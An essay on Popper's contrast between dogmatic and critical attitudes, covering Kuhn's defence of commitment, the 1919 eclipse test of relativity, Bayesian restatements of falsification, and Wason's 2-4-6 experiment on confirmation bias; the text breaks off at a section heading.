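# Popper's critical and dogmatic attitudes: trying to refute one's ideas rather than confirm them

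## Popper's two attitudes and why he thought science needs both

Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher of science, distinguished two ways of holding an idea. A person with the *dogmatic attitude* sticks to a first expectation, looks for confirmations of it and neglects refutations. A person with the *critical attitude* holds an idea tentatively, tries to refute it, and is ready to change or drop it. A refutation here is an accepted observation that contradicts a theory.

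Popper thought science needs some dogmatism as well as criticism, although people usually encounter his contrast between the two attitudes as advice to be critical rather than dogmatic. That advice has followers today in the rationalist community around the web forum LessWrong, and psychologists call a close relative of the dogmatic attitude confirmation bias. Philosophers still argue about whether Popper could consistently hold that science needs dogmatism.

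### Vienna, 1919

Popper's account in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962) begins just after the collapse of the Austrian Empire, when he was a student in a city full of revolutionary slogans and new theories. The four theories that interested him most were Einstein's relativity, Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis, and the "individual psychology" of Alfred Adler, a Viennese doctor who traced much of human behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper helped Adler in his social work with children in the working-class districts.

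Popper's friends who admired Marx, Freud or Adler saw confirmations everywhere. A Marxist found them on every page of the newspaper, in the news, in its slant, and especially in what the paper left out. Freudian analysts found them in their daily work with patients. They could explain even disbelief, by saying that doubters were protecting a class interest or suffering from a repression that no analyst had treated yet.

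In 1919 Popper described to Adler a case that did not seem to him particularly Adlerian. Adler easily explained it by inferiority feelings, though he had never seen the child. Slightly shocked, Popper asked how he could be so sure. "Because of my thousandfold experience," Adler said. Popper replied that with this new case his experience was presumably thousand-and-one-fold.

Popper's point was that Adler had read each earlier case in the light of the ones before it and then counted it as another confirmation, so the thousand cases may have been no sounder than this one. They showed only that he could interpret a case using his theory, which was easy to do. Popper imagines a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had achieved sublimation (the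 turning of a drive towards something society values). An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior, and that one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that either theory would fail to fit. Admirers saw this as the theories' great strength, but he came to see it as their weakness. Einstein's theory, by contrast, ruled out certain observations in advance, which made it what Popper called falsifiable.

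Popper's complaint about the three theories was not that they were false. Few people in his circle believed Einstein's theory was true either, and he thought Freud and Adler had seen much that was important.

Popper told all this from memory, 34 years after his exchange with Adler. The chapter, Popper's *Science* (1957), began as a lecture at Peterhouse, Cambridge, in the summer of 1953, part of a British Council course on contemporary British philosophy. C. A. Mace printed it in a 1957 collection as "Philosophy of Science: a Personal Report", and Popper then made it chapter 1 of *Conjectures and Refutations*, which scholars usually cite as a 1963 book. Adler died in 1937 and never gave his side. The philosopher of science John Norton wrote beside the opening in his copy of *Science*, "Creating the creation myth of a great discovery." However, the argument about the two men and the child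 doesn't depend on the anecdote being accurate.

### Expectations come before repetitions

Popper developed his account of the two attitudes in response to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Hume asked what justifies drawing conclusions about cases we have not observed from cases we have, and he found that nothing does. No valid argument leads from one to the other, and arguing that such conclusions have worked well so far relies on the same kind of inference. Popper accepted this completely, but he disagreed with Hume's explanation of why people believe in laws of nature. Hume thought the belief was a habit produced by repetition. After seeing one kind of event follow another many times, we come to expect it.

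Popper thought the facts were against this. Repetition mostly makes actions automatic. A pianist who repeats a hard passage stops attending to it, and a cyclist who began with a rule about which way to steer ends up forgetting the rule. Habits such as walking or feeding at certain hours start before repetition can have played any part. A single striking event is often enough to create a belief. Popper cites a report by F. Bäge, who held a lighted cigarette near the noses of young puppies. They sniffed once, ran away, and would not come back. A few days later they ran off sneezing at the sight of a cigarette, or even of white paper rolled into the same shape. Hume had admitted that one observation can create a belief, and explained this by habits formed over long sequences earlier in life, but young puppies have had little time to form such habits.

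His main argument is a logical one, and it runs like this:

- No two events are exactly alike, so what Hume calls repetition is really similarity.
- Things are similar only from some point of view. (What affects a person as the same thing over again may not affect a spider that way.)
- So before anything can count as a repetition, there must already be a point of view: a set of expectations, interests or assumptions.
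- Repetition therefore cannot have produced that point of view. If we try to explain it by still earlier repetitions, the same question comes up about those.

The puppies illustrate this too. The roll of paper was a repetition *for them* because they reacted to it as if it were a cigarette.

Popper thought that animals and people are born with their first expectations. A newborn baby "expects" to be fed in the sense that its responses fit being fed, which requires no conscious thought. This expectation can be wrong, since the baby may be abandoned and starve. Among the most important inborn expectations is that of finding regularities. Immanuel Kant held that the human intellect imposes its laws on nature. Popper agreed that we try to impose laws on nature, but denied that we must succeed, because those laws often turn out not to fit.

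Popper also considers the reasonable objection that someone could build an induction machine, which watches sequences of coloured counters and learns from repetition which colour follows which. He has no doubt that this is possible. But the builders must first decide what the machine's world consists of, which counters to treat as the same, and what sort of law it should look for, so they have already solved the problem of similarity for it.

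That reply is good as far as it goes, but it concedes that the machine learns from repetition once it has a standard of similarity, and nothing in the argument stops people from doing the same. Popper has shown only that repetition cannot be the whole explanation. He claims much more later in the chapter, where he says that induction is a myth and not even a psychological fact. Yet he had earlier allowed that mere repetition may create an expectation in exceptional cases, as when we notice that a clock has stopped ticking.

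### What the two attitudes share

According to Popper, we are born looking for regularities, so we also find some that are not there. This tendency leads to the dogmatic attitude, in which we expect regularities everywhere, treat events that do not fit as a kind of "background noise", and stick to our expectations when we ought to accept defeat.

The critical attitude shares with the dogmatic attitude what Popper calls "the quick adoption of a schema of expectations", whether a myth or a hypothesis. On his account, nobody waits for enough data before forming a view. He used to make the point by telling physics students in Vienna to take pencil and paper, observe carefully, and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. After adopting an idea, a dogmatic person keeps applying it and collecting confirmations, while a critical person looks for a test it might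 fail.

Popper illustrates the difference with Einstein and the amoeba. Both proceed by trial and error, but only the scientist consciously looks for his errors, using arguments and the most severe experiments available. A creature that cannot separate itself from its expectations dies when they are wrong, but people can put a theory into words and let it "suffer in our stead". Parusnikova, in *Popperův flirt s dogmatismem* ("Popper's Flirt with Dogmatism"), quotes blunter versions from Popper's later books, in which he says that the amoeba does not want to err while errors attract Einstein, and that we can let our theories die in our place.

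### Why criticism needs something to criticise

Popper writes that dogmatism "is to some extent necessary", and he has more than one reason. Popular summaries tend to leave this out, which makes the dogmatic attitude look like just an immature weakness to overcome.

Popper thought science needs some dogmatism partly because we can only deal with the world by forcing conjectures on it. He also thought that we reach good theories through successive approximations, so someone who gives up at the first bad result may never find out that they were very nearly right.

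Popper says criticism is "super-imposed upon" the dogmatic attitude more than opposed to it. Criticism needs raw material, namely beliefs that people hold more or less dogmatically, so he claims that science must begin with myths and the criticism of myths. He thought nearly all scientific theories descend from myths, as the theory of evolution does from one by the Greek philosopher Empedocles. A scientific tradition has two layers, unlike an older kind of tradition, because its teachers hand down both theories and the challenge to improve on them. Popper traces this practice to the school of Thales in ancient Greece.

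The point about raw material requires only that somebody believes the theory, and the critic can be someone else. The point about giving up too soon is riskier, because it means that the person who holds the theory should keep it for a while despite the evidence against it.

Popper may also have come late to the view that science needs dogmatism. Rowbottom (2011), in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, found only two places in Popper's publications before 1970 where he mentions this need: the "very nearly right" passage and a footnote he added when revising an older paper. Rowbottom asks, without settling the question, whether the passage was in the 1953 lecture or Popper added it after 1961, when Thomas Kuhn gave a talk in Oxford in praise of dogma.

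### Kuhn's case for commitment

Kuhn was an American historian and philosopher of science, best known for *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The Oxford talk appeared in 1963 as "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research". He claimed that mature sciences owe their success partly to commitment. Scientists in a field share a *paradigm*, meaning a ruling theory and its methods, instruments and model solutions. Most of the time they do what he called *normal science*, which means solving puzzles within the paradigm without questioning it.

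In passages that Rowbottom quotes, Kuhn says the paradigm helps scientists by giving them the rules of the game, a description of the pieces, and the sort of result to aim for. It confines them to a small range of esoteric problems, which they then study in more depth than anyone would otherwise attempt. Commitment also keeps them going, because few people would spend years on a puzzle they suspected had no solution. Every theory also has some findings that don't fit it, and Kuhn says a scientist who stops to examine each one will seldom get significant work done.

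In *Normal Science*, Schindler recounts one of Kuhn's examples. For about sixty years after Newton published his theory of gravitation, its predictions of the moon's motion did not match observations. Some people proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 the problem was solved within Newton's framework, without changing the law.

*On anomalies and scientific revolutions* (2025) examines how such a community could ever have a revolution. Kuhn answered that detailed work eventually isolates the places where the theory really fails. Committed scientists therefore learn when and where to become critical, while people who criticise everything at once do not.

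The word "dogma" may have made Kuhn's view of normal science sound worse than it was. According to Schindler, Kuhn used "dogmatism" of normal science only once in that paper, meant by it mainly a deep commitment, and later forbade anyone to reprint the piece. Schindler argues that the commitment is reasonable, since scientists adopt a paradigm because it solves problems that its rivals could not. The Newtonian physicists' commitment does not look like blind faith, since they knew from 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not fit their theory, were desperate for a solution, and switched to Einstein's theory once they had it. Still, Kuhn also wrote that a field becomes a science when it abandons critical discourse, and Schindler has to work rather hard to reconcile that sentence with this milder reading.

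Popper answered Kuhn in "Normal Science and its Dangers", an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, which grew out of a 1965 London colloquium. He conceded that normal science exists and that he had been only dimly aware of it. But he felt sorry for the normal scientist, whom he saw as a victim of indoctrination who had learned a technique without asking for the reasons behind it, and he called the spread of such training a danger to science and even to civilisation.

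Yet in the same essay he writes, "I have always stressed the need for some dogmatism," although Rowbottom found few places where he did so. His reason is that scientists who give in to criticism too easily will never learn where the real power of their theories lies. Popper insists that this differs from the dogmatism Kuhn wants, in which one ruling dogma dominates a field for long periods. He replies that the history of science often looks different. In his example, continuous theories of matter, atomic theories, and mixtures of the two have competed since antiquity, and their supporters argued fruitfully throughout. He also denies that rational discussion needs a shared framework. He says people are prisoners of their theories at any given moment, but can break out into a roomier prison whenever they try.

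The two men agree that scientists should sometimes defend a theory that is in trouble, but they disagree about how long the defence should last and whether a whole field should join in.

### How much is enough?

Parusnikova, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds that Popper never specifies how much dogmatism is good. She finds no guidance on how long scientists may shelter a theory from criticism, or on whether the individual, the team, its leader or whoever is paying decides when the time is up. Popper liked to draw the growth of knowledge as a chain, P1 → TT → EE → P2, in which a problem leads to a tentative theory, then to the elimination of errors, then to a new problem. Parusnikova points out that, to allow for dogmatism, he would have to add a step between the theory and the elimination of errors. She labels it "(dd)", for dogmatic defence, in small letters to mock his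 caution about it.

Parusnikova's best example is Uranus. Astronomers found that the planet strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, which, taken strictly, refuted the theory. They supposed instead that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and this led them to discover Neptune. Popper approved, but Parusnikova says that this is easy with hindsight and that nobody at the time could have known they were right to keep the theory. Mercury's orbit supports her point. It didn't fit Newton's theory either, and physicists again kept the theory, but this time the theory was wrong.

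She also uses Popper's own psychology to argue against him. If people are dogmatic by nature and learn to criticise only with effort, dogmatism needs no encouragement. Scientists' ambitions and grants depend on their theories, so they are unlikely to abandon them too quickly. She concludes that any dogmatism ruins Popper's philosophy.

She seems right that Popper doesn't say how much dogmatism science needs, but wrong to conclude that it needs none. If astronomers had dropped Newton's theory at the first observation that didn't fit, they would have missed Neptune. Popper's rule for repairing a theory was that an added assumption must not make it harder to test. Assuming an unseen planet meets this rule, because observers can look for the planet and fail to find it. The rule helps distinguish an honest repair from an ad hoc rescue, a change made only to escape a refutation, but it doesn't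 specify how long to keep trying to repair a theory.

Rowbottom thinks Popper and Kuhn should have asked how a group of scientists should behave, rather than how each scientist should. A group might include two dogmatists who refuse to give up their rival theories and attack each other's, and a third scientist who has no stake in the dispute and judges between them. Even if no member is open-minded about everything, the group can criticise any belief as long as at least one member is willing to question it. The dogmatists may even be useful, because they will try repairs to their theories that a more balanced colleague would not bother with.

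This answers the worry about the individual and fits Popper's point about raw material, but it still doesn't provide the missing measure. Rowbottom himself says the question becomes how to strike the balance between the roles. Parusnikova, who discusses an earlier version of his proposal, thinks it naive to trust that scientific communities will supply enough criticism on their own.

### How much of this is psychology

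Some of what Popper says about the two attitudes is speculation. He states that dogmatic thinking and a pleasure in rites and repetition are characteristic of children and "primitives" (his word), but offers no evidence about either group. He is more careful about neurosis, saying only that he is "inclined to suggest" that most neuroses come from a partly arrested development of the critical attitude, perhaps after a shock that leaves a person in greater need of certainty. He compares this to an injured leg that stiffens because its owner is afraid to move it. He cites no patients and no studies of people, only unnamed experiments in which animals became neurotic when faced with difficulties.

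Popper's case depends only partly on these psychological guesses. The warning against giving up too soon is advice about method, and it would hold even for scientists who had never been dogmatic as children. The claim that criticism grows on top of dogmatic belief depends more on the psychology, since it is partly about which attitude comes first in a life or a culture. Popper told his audience that his treatment of the logic of science was completely independent of all psychological considerations. He said that as long as they did not insist that people make inductions, they could forget his whole story except for two logical points: Hume's argument that observations never prove a law, and Popper's own remarks on what makes a theory testable.

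## What makes a test count

Hume argued that observations can never prove a law. Popper's view of testing starts from the fact that they can contradict one. Fifty million white swans don't prove that all swans are white, since the next swan may be black, but a single black swan contradicts the claim. The reverse is true of claims that something exists. One black swan proves the claim that there is a black swan, but no number of white ones can refute it, because a black one may be somewhere nobody has looked.

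Scientific laws mostly have the form "all swans are white", and each of them forbids something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of the conservation of energy, which amounts to saying that there is no perpetual motion machine. Popper called a theory falsifiable if it rules out at least one possible observation. The more a theory rules out, the easier it is to refute, and he counted this in its favour.

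Popper uses the drowning child to illustrate theories that rule out nothing. Freud's and Adler's theories can each explain both the murder and the rescue, so neither act can count against them, and therefore neither can support them. This argument is a little hasty, since it relies on Popper's failure to think of any behaviour that would not fit. Someone might still work out a version of Freud's theory that specifies which childhoods lead to which acts, and that version would rule out some acts. Popper allowed for this in *Science*, where he expected that much of what Freud and Adler saw might one day belong to a testable psychology.

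### The eclipse of 1919

According to Einstein's general theory of relativity, which he completed in 1915, the sun's gravity bends starlight that passes close to it. Stars that appear close to the sun are visible only during a total eclipse, so astronomers photograph them then, photograph the same stars at night some months earlier or later, and measure how far they seem to have moved.

*A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field* (Dyson, Eddington and Davidson, 1920) set out three possibilities for a star seen at the sun's edge. Gravity might not affect light. If light has weight and Newton's law holds, the star should appear to shift by 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). If Einstein was right, it should appear to shift by 1.75. Einstein's theory had no adjustable number that he could have changed to fit a different result.

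Britain sent one expedition to Sobral in Brazil and another to Principe, an island off West Africa, with three telescopes between them. The table gives their results, with uncertainties as standard deviations. The last three columns show how many standard deviations separate each result from each of the three predictions, as calculated in *The 1919 Eclipse Results that Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors* (Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, 2020).

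| Telescope | Measured shift (arcseconds) | From Einstein's 1.75 | From the Newtonian 0.87 | From zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.3 | 6.2 | 11.0 |
| Principe, astrograph | 1.61 ± 0.45 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Sobral, astrograph | 0.93 (set aside) | – | – | – |

A clear result near zero or near 0.87, the Newtonian figure, would have counted against Einstein. Popper stresses the first and says the theory would have been "simply refuted" if the effect had definitely been absent. In a footnote he admits that this is a slight oversimplification, because about half the effect follows from classical physics if light behaves like a stream of particles. So observers had to measure how much light bends to distinguish Einstein's theory from Newton's. That distinction rested mostly on one telescope's measurements, since the Principe result on its own fits the Newtonian figure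 tolerably well.

The third telescope gave a figure close to the Newtonian one, and the astronomers gave it little weight. Its star images were out of focus during the eclipse, and it was back in focus the same evening. The plates gave either 0.93 or 1.52, depending on what the astronomers assumed had gone wrong. In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that discounting this telescope showed Eddington's bias towards Einstein, but Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody found that they had confused the scatter among the plates with the full uncertainty of the plates' average. Combining all three sets of data in any standard way still gives a value slightly above Einstein's.

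It also matters who decided to reject the plates and when. According to *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019), Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, made the decision, and he did not share Eddington's enthusiasm for the theory. He relied partly on Davidson, who had operated the telescope and judged it untrustworthy before anyone began analysing the data. Will (2014), in *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light*, reports that astronomers remeasured the rejected plates in 1979 with modern equipment and got 1.55 ± 0.34, which agrees with Einstein's prediction. Dyson seems to have been right, but he still set aside a result that went against the theory, as a dogmatic person would have done.

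### How theories escape

Popper describes several ways to protect a theory from refutation. One is to make predictions so vague that they can hardly fail, which he calls a soothsayer's trick and accuses astrologers of using. Another is to reinterpret the theory and the evidence to make them agree. He thought Marx's followers did this with Marx's early account of the coming social revolution, which he considered testable and already shown to be false. A third is to rescue the theory ad hoc, which Popper says is always possible but lowers or destroys the theory's scientific status.

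The trouble is that honest scientists also explain failures away, and often they have to. The French physicist Pierre Duhem saw why, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine later took up the point. No theory predicts an observation by itself. It does so only together with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the circumstances and so on. The logic runs like this:

- The theory and its auxiliary assumptions together imply a certain observation.
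- The observation does not occur.
- So the theory is false, or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions is. Logic alone doesn't settle which.

The auxiliary assumptions in the 1919 eclipse test included that the telescopes stayed in focus and that gas around the sun wasn't bending the light. Dyson and colleagues addressed the second assumption by calculating how dense the gas would have to be to produce the shift, and the required density was implausibly high.

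Einstein's theory also faced apparent counterevidence at the time. It predicted a slight reddening of the lines in the sun's spectrum, which Charles St. John, an astronomer in California, had looked for and not found. Dyson and colleagues wrote that if his result was final, the theory would need considerable changes. In July 1919, the American astronomers William Campbell and Heber Curtis reported no bending of light on plates from two earlier eclipses. Anyone who strictly applied the rule that one counterexample is enough would have dropped relativity before the British results came out. Will says that truly reliable measurements of the sun's reddening came only in 1962 and 1972, and modern measurements of the bending of light agree with Einstein to within a small fraction of a percent.

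Popper knew about this problem and replied that scientists must lay down criteria of refutation beforehand, by agreeing which observations would refute the theory. He asked what response from a patient would refute psychoanalysis itself, as opposed to one analyst's diagnosis, and whether analysts had ever discussed the question. He suspected that concepts such as ambivalence would make it hard for them to agree on such criteria.

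This rule stops people from inventing excuses after the fact, but nobody can list every possible fault in advance. The eclipse astronomers knew that heat might distort their mirrors, but they could not have said beforehand which plates to distrust. However, as Gelman and Shalizi (2010) point out in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, scientists can often test a suspect assumption separately. For example, they can check a telescope's focus without assuming anything about gravity.

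Imre Lakatos, whom Popper taught at the London School of Economics, proposed judging a repair to a theory by whether it predicts something new. He called repairs that do so progressive, and said a research programme degenerates when its repairs only save the core theory from the data. A reader's comment on Gelman's *Gathering of philosophers and physicists unaware of modern reconciliation of Bayes and Popper* quotes Lakatos as saying that "dramatic, unexpected, stunning predictions" are what really count. Lakatos thought refutations mattered much less than Popper had claimed, because every programme grows in an "ocean of anomalies".

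Neptune is the obvious success, since Johann Galle found it in 1846 after Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams had calculated where a planet disturbing Uranus should be. In 1859 Le Verrier noticed that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, and he proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. Vulcan does not exist, although people reported seeing it many times and astronomers were still looking for it during eclipses in the 1900s.

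Vulcan was an honest repair. It was as testable as Neptune, and the same man proposed both for the same kind of reason, but the prediction of Vulcan failed. Lakatos's test therefore separates the two cases only after somebody has looked for the planet, and like Popper's rule about repairs, it gives no criterion for when to stop looking. It works better against people who keep believing in Vulcan after decades of failed searches, as some critics of relativity did.

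### Evidence as probability

Rationalist writers took over much of this and restated it using probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays shaped LessWrong, did so in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Let H be a hypothesis and E a possible observation. P(H) is the probability you give H now, and P(H|E) is the probability you should give it if you observe E. Then:

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not-E)P(not-E)

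If H is true, it is true either with E or without it, so P(H) is the sum of the probabilities of those two cases, which are the two terms on the right of the formula. Your present probability of H is therefore the average of your possible later ones, weighted by how likely you are to end up with each. If observing E would make you more confident in H, failing to observe it must make you less confident.

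Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote a book against the trials in 1631. A bad life counted as proof of the accused's guilt, but so did a good one, because witches supposedly tried to seem virtuous. Fear in prison was a sign of guilt, and so was calm. By the formula, opposite findings can't both be evidence of guilt, since an average can't be lower than everything that goes into it. But someone watching one trial would hear only half of each argument, and it might sound reasonable. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions in advance, which is close to Popper's rule about criteria of refutation.

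The theorem holds only for a fixed hypothesis. Someone who reinterprets H after seeing the evidence can make either result seem to support it. A theory with an added assumption can never be more probable than the theory alone.

The same arithmetic explains why risky predictions are worth more. Suppose you give a theory a probability of 0.6 and its only rival the remaining 0.4. If the theory gives E a probability of 0.95 and the rival gives it 0.05, the total probability of E is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. The theory contributes 0.57 of that, so observing E raises the theory's probability to 0.57 / 0.59, or about 0.97. The table also shows the results for rivals that give E a higher probability.

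| Probability the rival gives E | Theory's probability if E occurs | Theory's probability if E does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The theory gives E the same high probability in every row, but the rows differ in how much we would expect E without the theory. In the last row, the rival makes E just as probable, so the test is worthless. Popper likewise held that a confirmation should count only if, without knowing the theory, we would have expected a different result.

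The eclipse results fit this pattern. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve, the Principe result is only about 3.7 times as probable on Einstein's figure as on the Newtonian one. For the 4-inch telescope at Sobral, the ratio is in the tens of millions. Nobody should take that number literally, because the chance of an undetected fault in the equipment is far higher than one in tens of millions.

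Theories like Freud's do badly for a related reason. Arbital's *Bayesian view of scientific virtues* imagines a caveman, Thag, who believes that rocks do what they want. His theory explains equally well a rock that falls, a rock that rises and a rock that does something else. But the probabilities must add up to 1, so it can give each outcome only a third, which is the same as saying "I don't know". His friend Grek gives falling 95%. When the rock falls, the evidence favours her theory by about three to one. It can gain that much only because it gave the other outcomes so little probability, and it would have done worse than Thag's if the rock had risen.

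### Whether confirmation exists

In *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem*, Yudkowsky claims that Popper's philosophy is a special case of these rules. If a theory makes a result nearly certain and the result doesn't happen, the theory's probability collapses, which is Popper's refutation. If the result does happen, the theory gains less, because another theory, perhaps one nobody has thought of, may also predict it. Newton's theory made a huge number of successful predictions, but Einstein's theory turned out to make nearly all of them too. Yudkowsky says Popper was wrong to deny that confirmation exists, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says more bluntly that "Popper was wrong." On Yudkowsky's view, refutation is usually stronger than confirmation, but both are matters of probability and follow the same rules.

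The table above supports the view that both follow the same rules. In its first row, success and failure are equally strong evidence, at 19 to 1 in either direction. The asymmetry Popper noticed appears when the rivals also give E a reasonable probability, or when we don't know all the rivals, as is usual in science.

Arbital also uses probabilities to explain why Newton's theory survived the anomaly in Uranus's orbit but not the one in Mercury's. Nobody had a better theory for Uranus, whereas Einstein's theory fitted Mercury's orbit exactly. Any later theory will have to do at least as well as Einstein's, so Newton's exact theory will not return. Arbital adds that some claims become permanently safe, such as that DNA carries genetic information, because they would remain roughly true even if physicists changed their minds about what atoms are made of.

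Popper's followers, who call themselves critical rationalists, have two main replies. The first is that Yudkowsky misread him. In *Bayesianism versus Critical Rationalism*, a 2011 LessWrong discussion, one commenter objected that an apparent black swan might be a painted swan or a goose, so even a refutation is only probable. A defender of Popper answered that Popper had dealt with this from the start and held that all knowledge is fallible, but that "uncertain does not mean probabilistic".

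The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Popper distinguished the logic of refutation, in which one counterexample is enough to refute a theory, from the practice, in which one is never enough. Scientists have to decide whether to accept the observation that contradicts the theory. Popper compared this decision to a jury's verdict, which follows rules and evidence but may be mistaken, and which a later court can overturn. So the fact that refutations can be mistaken is not an objection to his view.

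Their second reply is that Popper wasn't looking for probable theories. A theory with more content can be wrong in more ways. "Planets move in ellipses" is less probable than "planets move in closed curves", since every ellipse is a closed curve, but it is more useful and easier to test. Someone who only wanted to be probably right could manage it by saying almost nothing. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) argues that we need only a test on which one theory does better than another, because the result gives us a reason to prefer the better one without claiming that it is probably true.

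This is a good argument against choosing theories for their high starting probability, but Bayesians needn't do that. They can agree that a bold theory starts out improbable and say that its probability rises more when its predictions succeed. The critical rationalists' position is weakest when someone has to act. An engineer who relies on a well-tested theory to build a bridge wants to know whether the bridge will hold next year. The fact that the theory has done best so far helps only if past success is evidence about the future, and Popper denied that it is. The Bayesians seem right that surviving a severe test should make us more confident in a theory.

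### Checking the whole set of theories

The Bayesian calculation has its own weakness because it compares only the theories put into it. In the worked example, the theory and its rival shared all the probability. If both were false, the calculation would still divide all the probability between them, and it might assign nearly all of it to the less bad one.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi try to combine Bayes with Popper by using Bayesian methods to work out what follows from a model, then comparing the model with the data to see where it fails. They say that every model used in social science is false, so there is little point in calculating the probability that one of them is true.

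One of their examples comes from Gelman's work on the redrawing of electoral districts in American states. He and a colleague started with the usual model, which assumed that redistricting shifted the advantage between the parties by a constant amount. When they plotted the data, the model plainly didn't fit. Redistricting mainly shrank whatever advantage either party already had. Gelman and Shalizi stress that the graph refuted the first model before anyone had specified an alternative, which a comparison of probabilities could not have done.

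They side with Popper more than with most Bayesians, but they don't accept his account of testing as it stands. His basic rule was that a theory is false if it implies something false. Many statistical models give every possible result some probability, so no single result contradicts them. A test of such a model counts to the extent that it is severe, meaning how likely it would have been to reveal a fault if there had been one.

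Bayes's theorem is good for weighing the theories we have, and it shows exactly how much a successful prediction supports a theory, which Popper never managed to do. Popper's advice to keep looking for failures, even when one theory is far ahead of its rivals, is better for finding out that all of our theories are wrong.

Gelman goes further in a comment under his blog post, saying that philosophically he sees no sense in talking about the probability that a hypothesis is true, although he grants that such calculations are often useful. A statistician with thousands of survey responses to plot can accept this more easily than someone who has to decide about a single event before it happens. That person may have no data yet to check a model against, and the decision will still depend on how likely the event seems.

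## How people and language models test their guesses

Popper told people to look for failures in their ideas. Since 1960, psychologists have studied whether people do this without being told, mostly under the name "confirmation bias". The name covers at least three habits, and *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) reviews the evidence for all of them.

In biased search, people tend to look for evidence that would support what they already believe rather than evidence against it. In biased reading, they interpret evidence as favouring their belief. The psychologists Darley and Gross showed two groups the same video of a girl taking a school test. The group that believed she came from a well-off home rated her above her grade level, and the group that believed she came from a poor home rated her below it. In biased memory, people misremember the evidence. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn gave children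 and young adults evidence against theories they favoured, and they tended to recall it later as fitting the theory better than it had. Some instead misremembered the theory in a way that made it fit the evidence better.

Popper's description of the dogmatic attitude covers biased search for evidence and biased interpretation of it, but not biased memory. His stories from Vienna are mostly about interpretation. When Popper told Adler about a child, Adler immediately fitted the case to his theory, though he had not gone looking for it. Adler had his own theory to protect, but Nickerson notes that people treat evidence unfairly even when they have nothing at stake, which is harder to explain. The best-known experiment in the field studied how people search for evidence when they have no reason to care about the answer.

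### Wason's number game

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students in London that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. They had to find the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them. After each set, he told them whether it fitted. They were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. If it was wrong, he told them so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

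The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. The table shows how a 19-year-old student found it, in 17 minutes.

| Numbers she tried | Answer | Rule she then announced |
|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24, 1-3-5 | all yes | Start with any number and add two each time |
| 2-6-10, 1-50-99 | both yes | The middle number is the average of the other two |
| 3-10-17, 0-3-6 | both yes | Neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount |
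| 12-8-4 | no | Add the same number each time |
| 1-4-9 | yes | Any three numbers in order of size |

All four sets in the top row fit both her first rule and the true rule, so she would hear "yes" every time. A set such as 2-4-7, which increases but not by two, would have refuted her guess at once. In her next three announcements, she gave almost the same rule in different words. Wason saw other students do this too, and it reminded him of magical thinking, in which people blame a failed spell on how somebody pronounced it.

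Only 6 of the 29 students announced the right rule first time, though 21 found it in the end. To see how they had got there, Wason compared the sets each student tried with the reasons they had written down. Among the six who were right first time, the ratio of sets that contradicted a reason to sets that fitted it averaged 1.79. Among the 22 whose first announcement was wrong, it averaged 0.24. (One student never announced a rule.)

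These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in attitude. The six students tried an average of eight sets each before announcing anything, while the others tried fewer than four. Wason also compared each reason with every later set, including sets the student tried after moving on to another idea. So a student who kept having new ideas would get a high ratio without trying to refute any of them.

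Of the thirteen students who announced exactly one wrong rule, ten announced the correct rule next. They could find it once Wason told them their guess was wrong, but outside the laboratory nobody is there to tell them. Even after Wason rejected a rule, the next set a student tried still fitted that rule in just over half the cases.

Wason wrote that the task demands the critical attitude Popper described. In 1962 another psychologist, Wetherick, objected that nobody can tell from a set of numbers what the person was trying to do. For example, the student's 1-4-9 refuted the rule she had just announced, but she wrote that she chose it because it fitted her new one. Wason replied with more experiments and maintained that many people did not understand refutation.

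Yudkowsky brought the game to rationalist readers in *Positive Bias*. His imaginary student tries 4-6-2 (no), 4-6-8 (yes) and 10-12-14 (yes), then writes down a rule. Yudkowsky thinks "confirmation bias" is the wrong name for this mistake, because trying only examples that should fit is different from protecting a belief, and nobody is attached to a rule about numbers. He also doubts that knowing about the mistake prevents it, since he had read a great deal about confirmation bias and still missed the catch when he first read about the game. He thinks people have to retrain the habit. He says only 21% of Wason's students guessed the rule, but that figure counts only their first announcements and leaves out the 15 who guessed it later.

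The first reader to comment on the essay thought the students' method was often a good one. Suppose the true rule is that the third number is the sum of the first two, and you guess that it is the first minus the second. You try 4, 6, −2, which fits your guess, and the answer "no" immediately refutes the guess. If you had tried 4, 6, 8, which fits neither rule, you would have learned nothing from the "no".

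### When a positive test can refute

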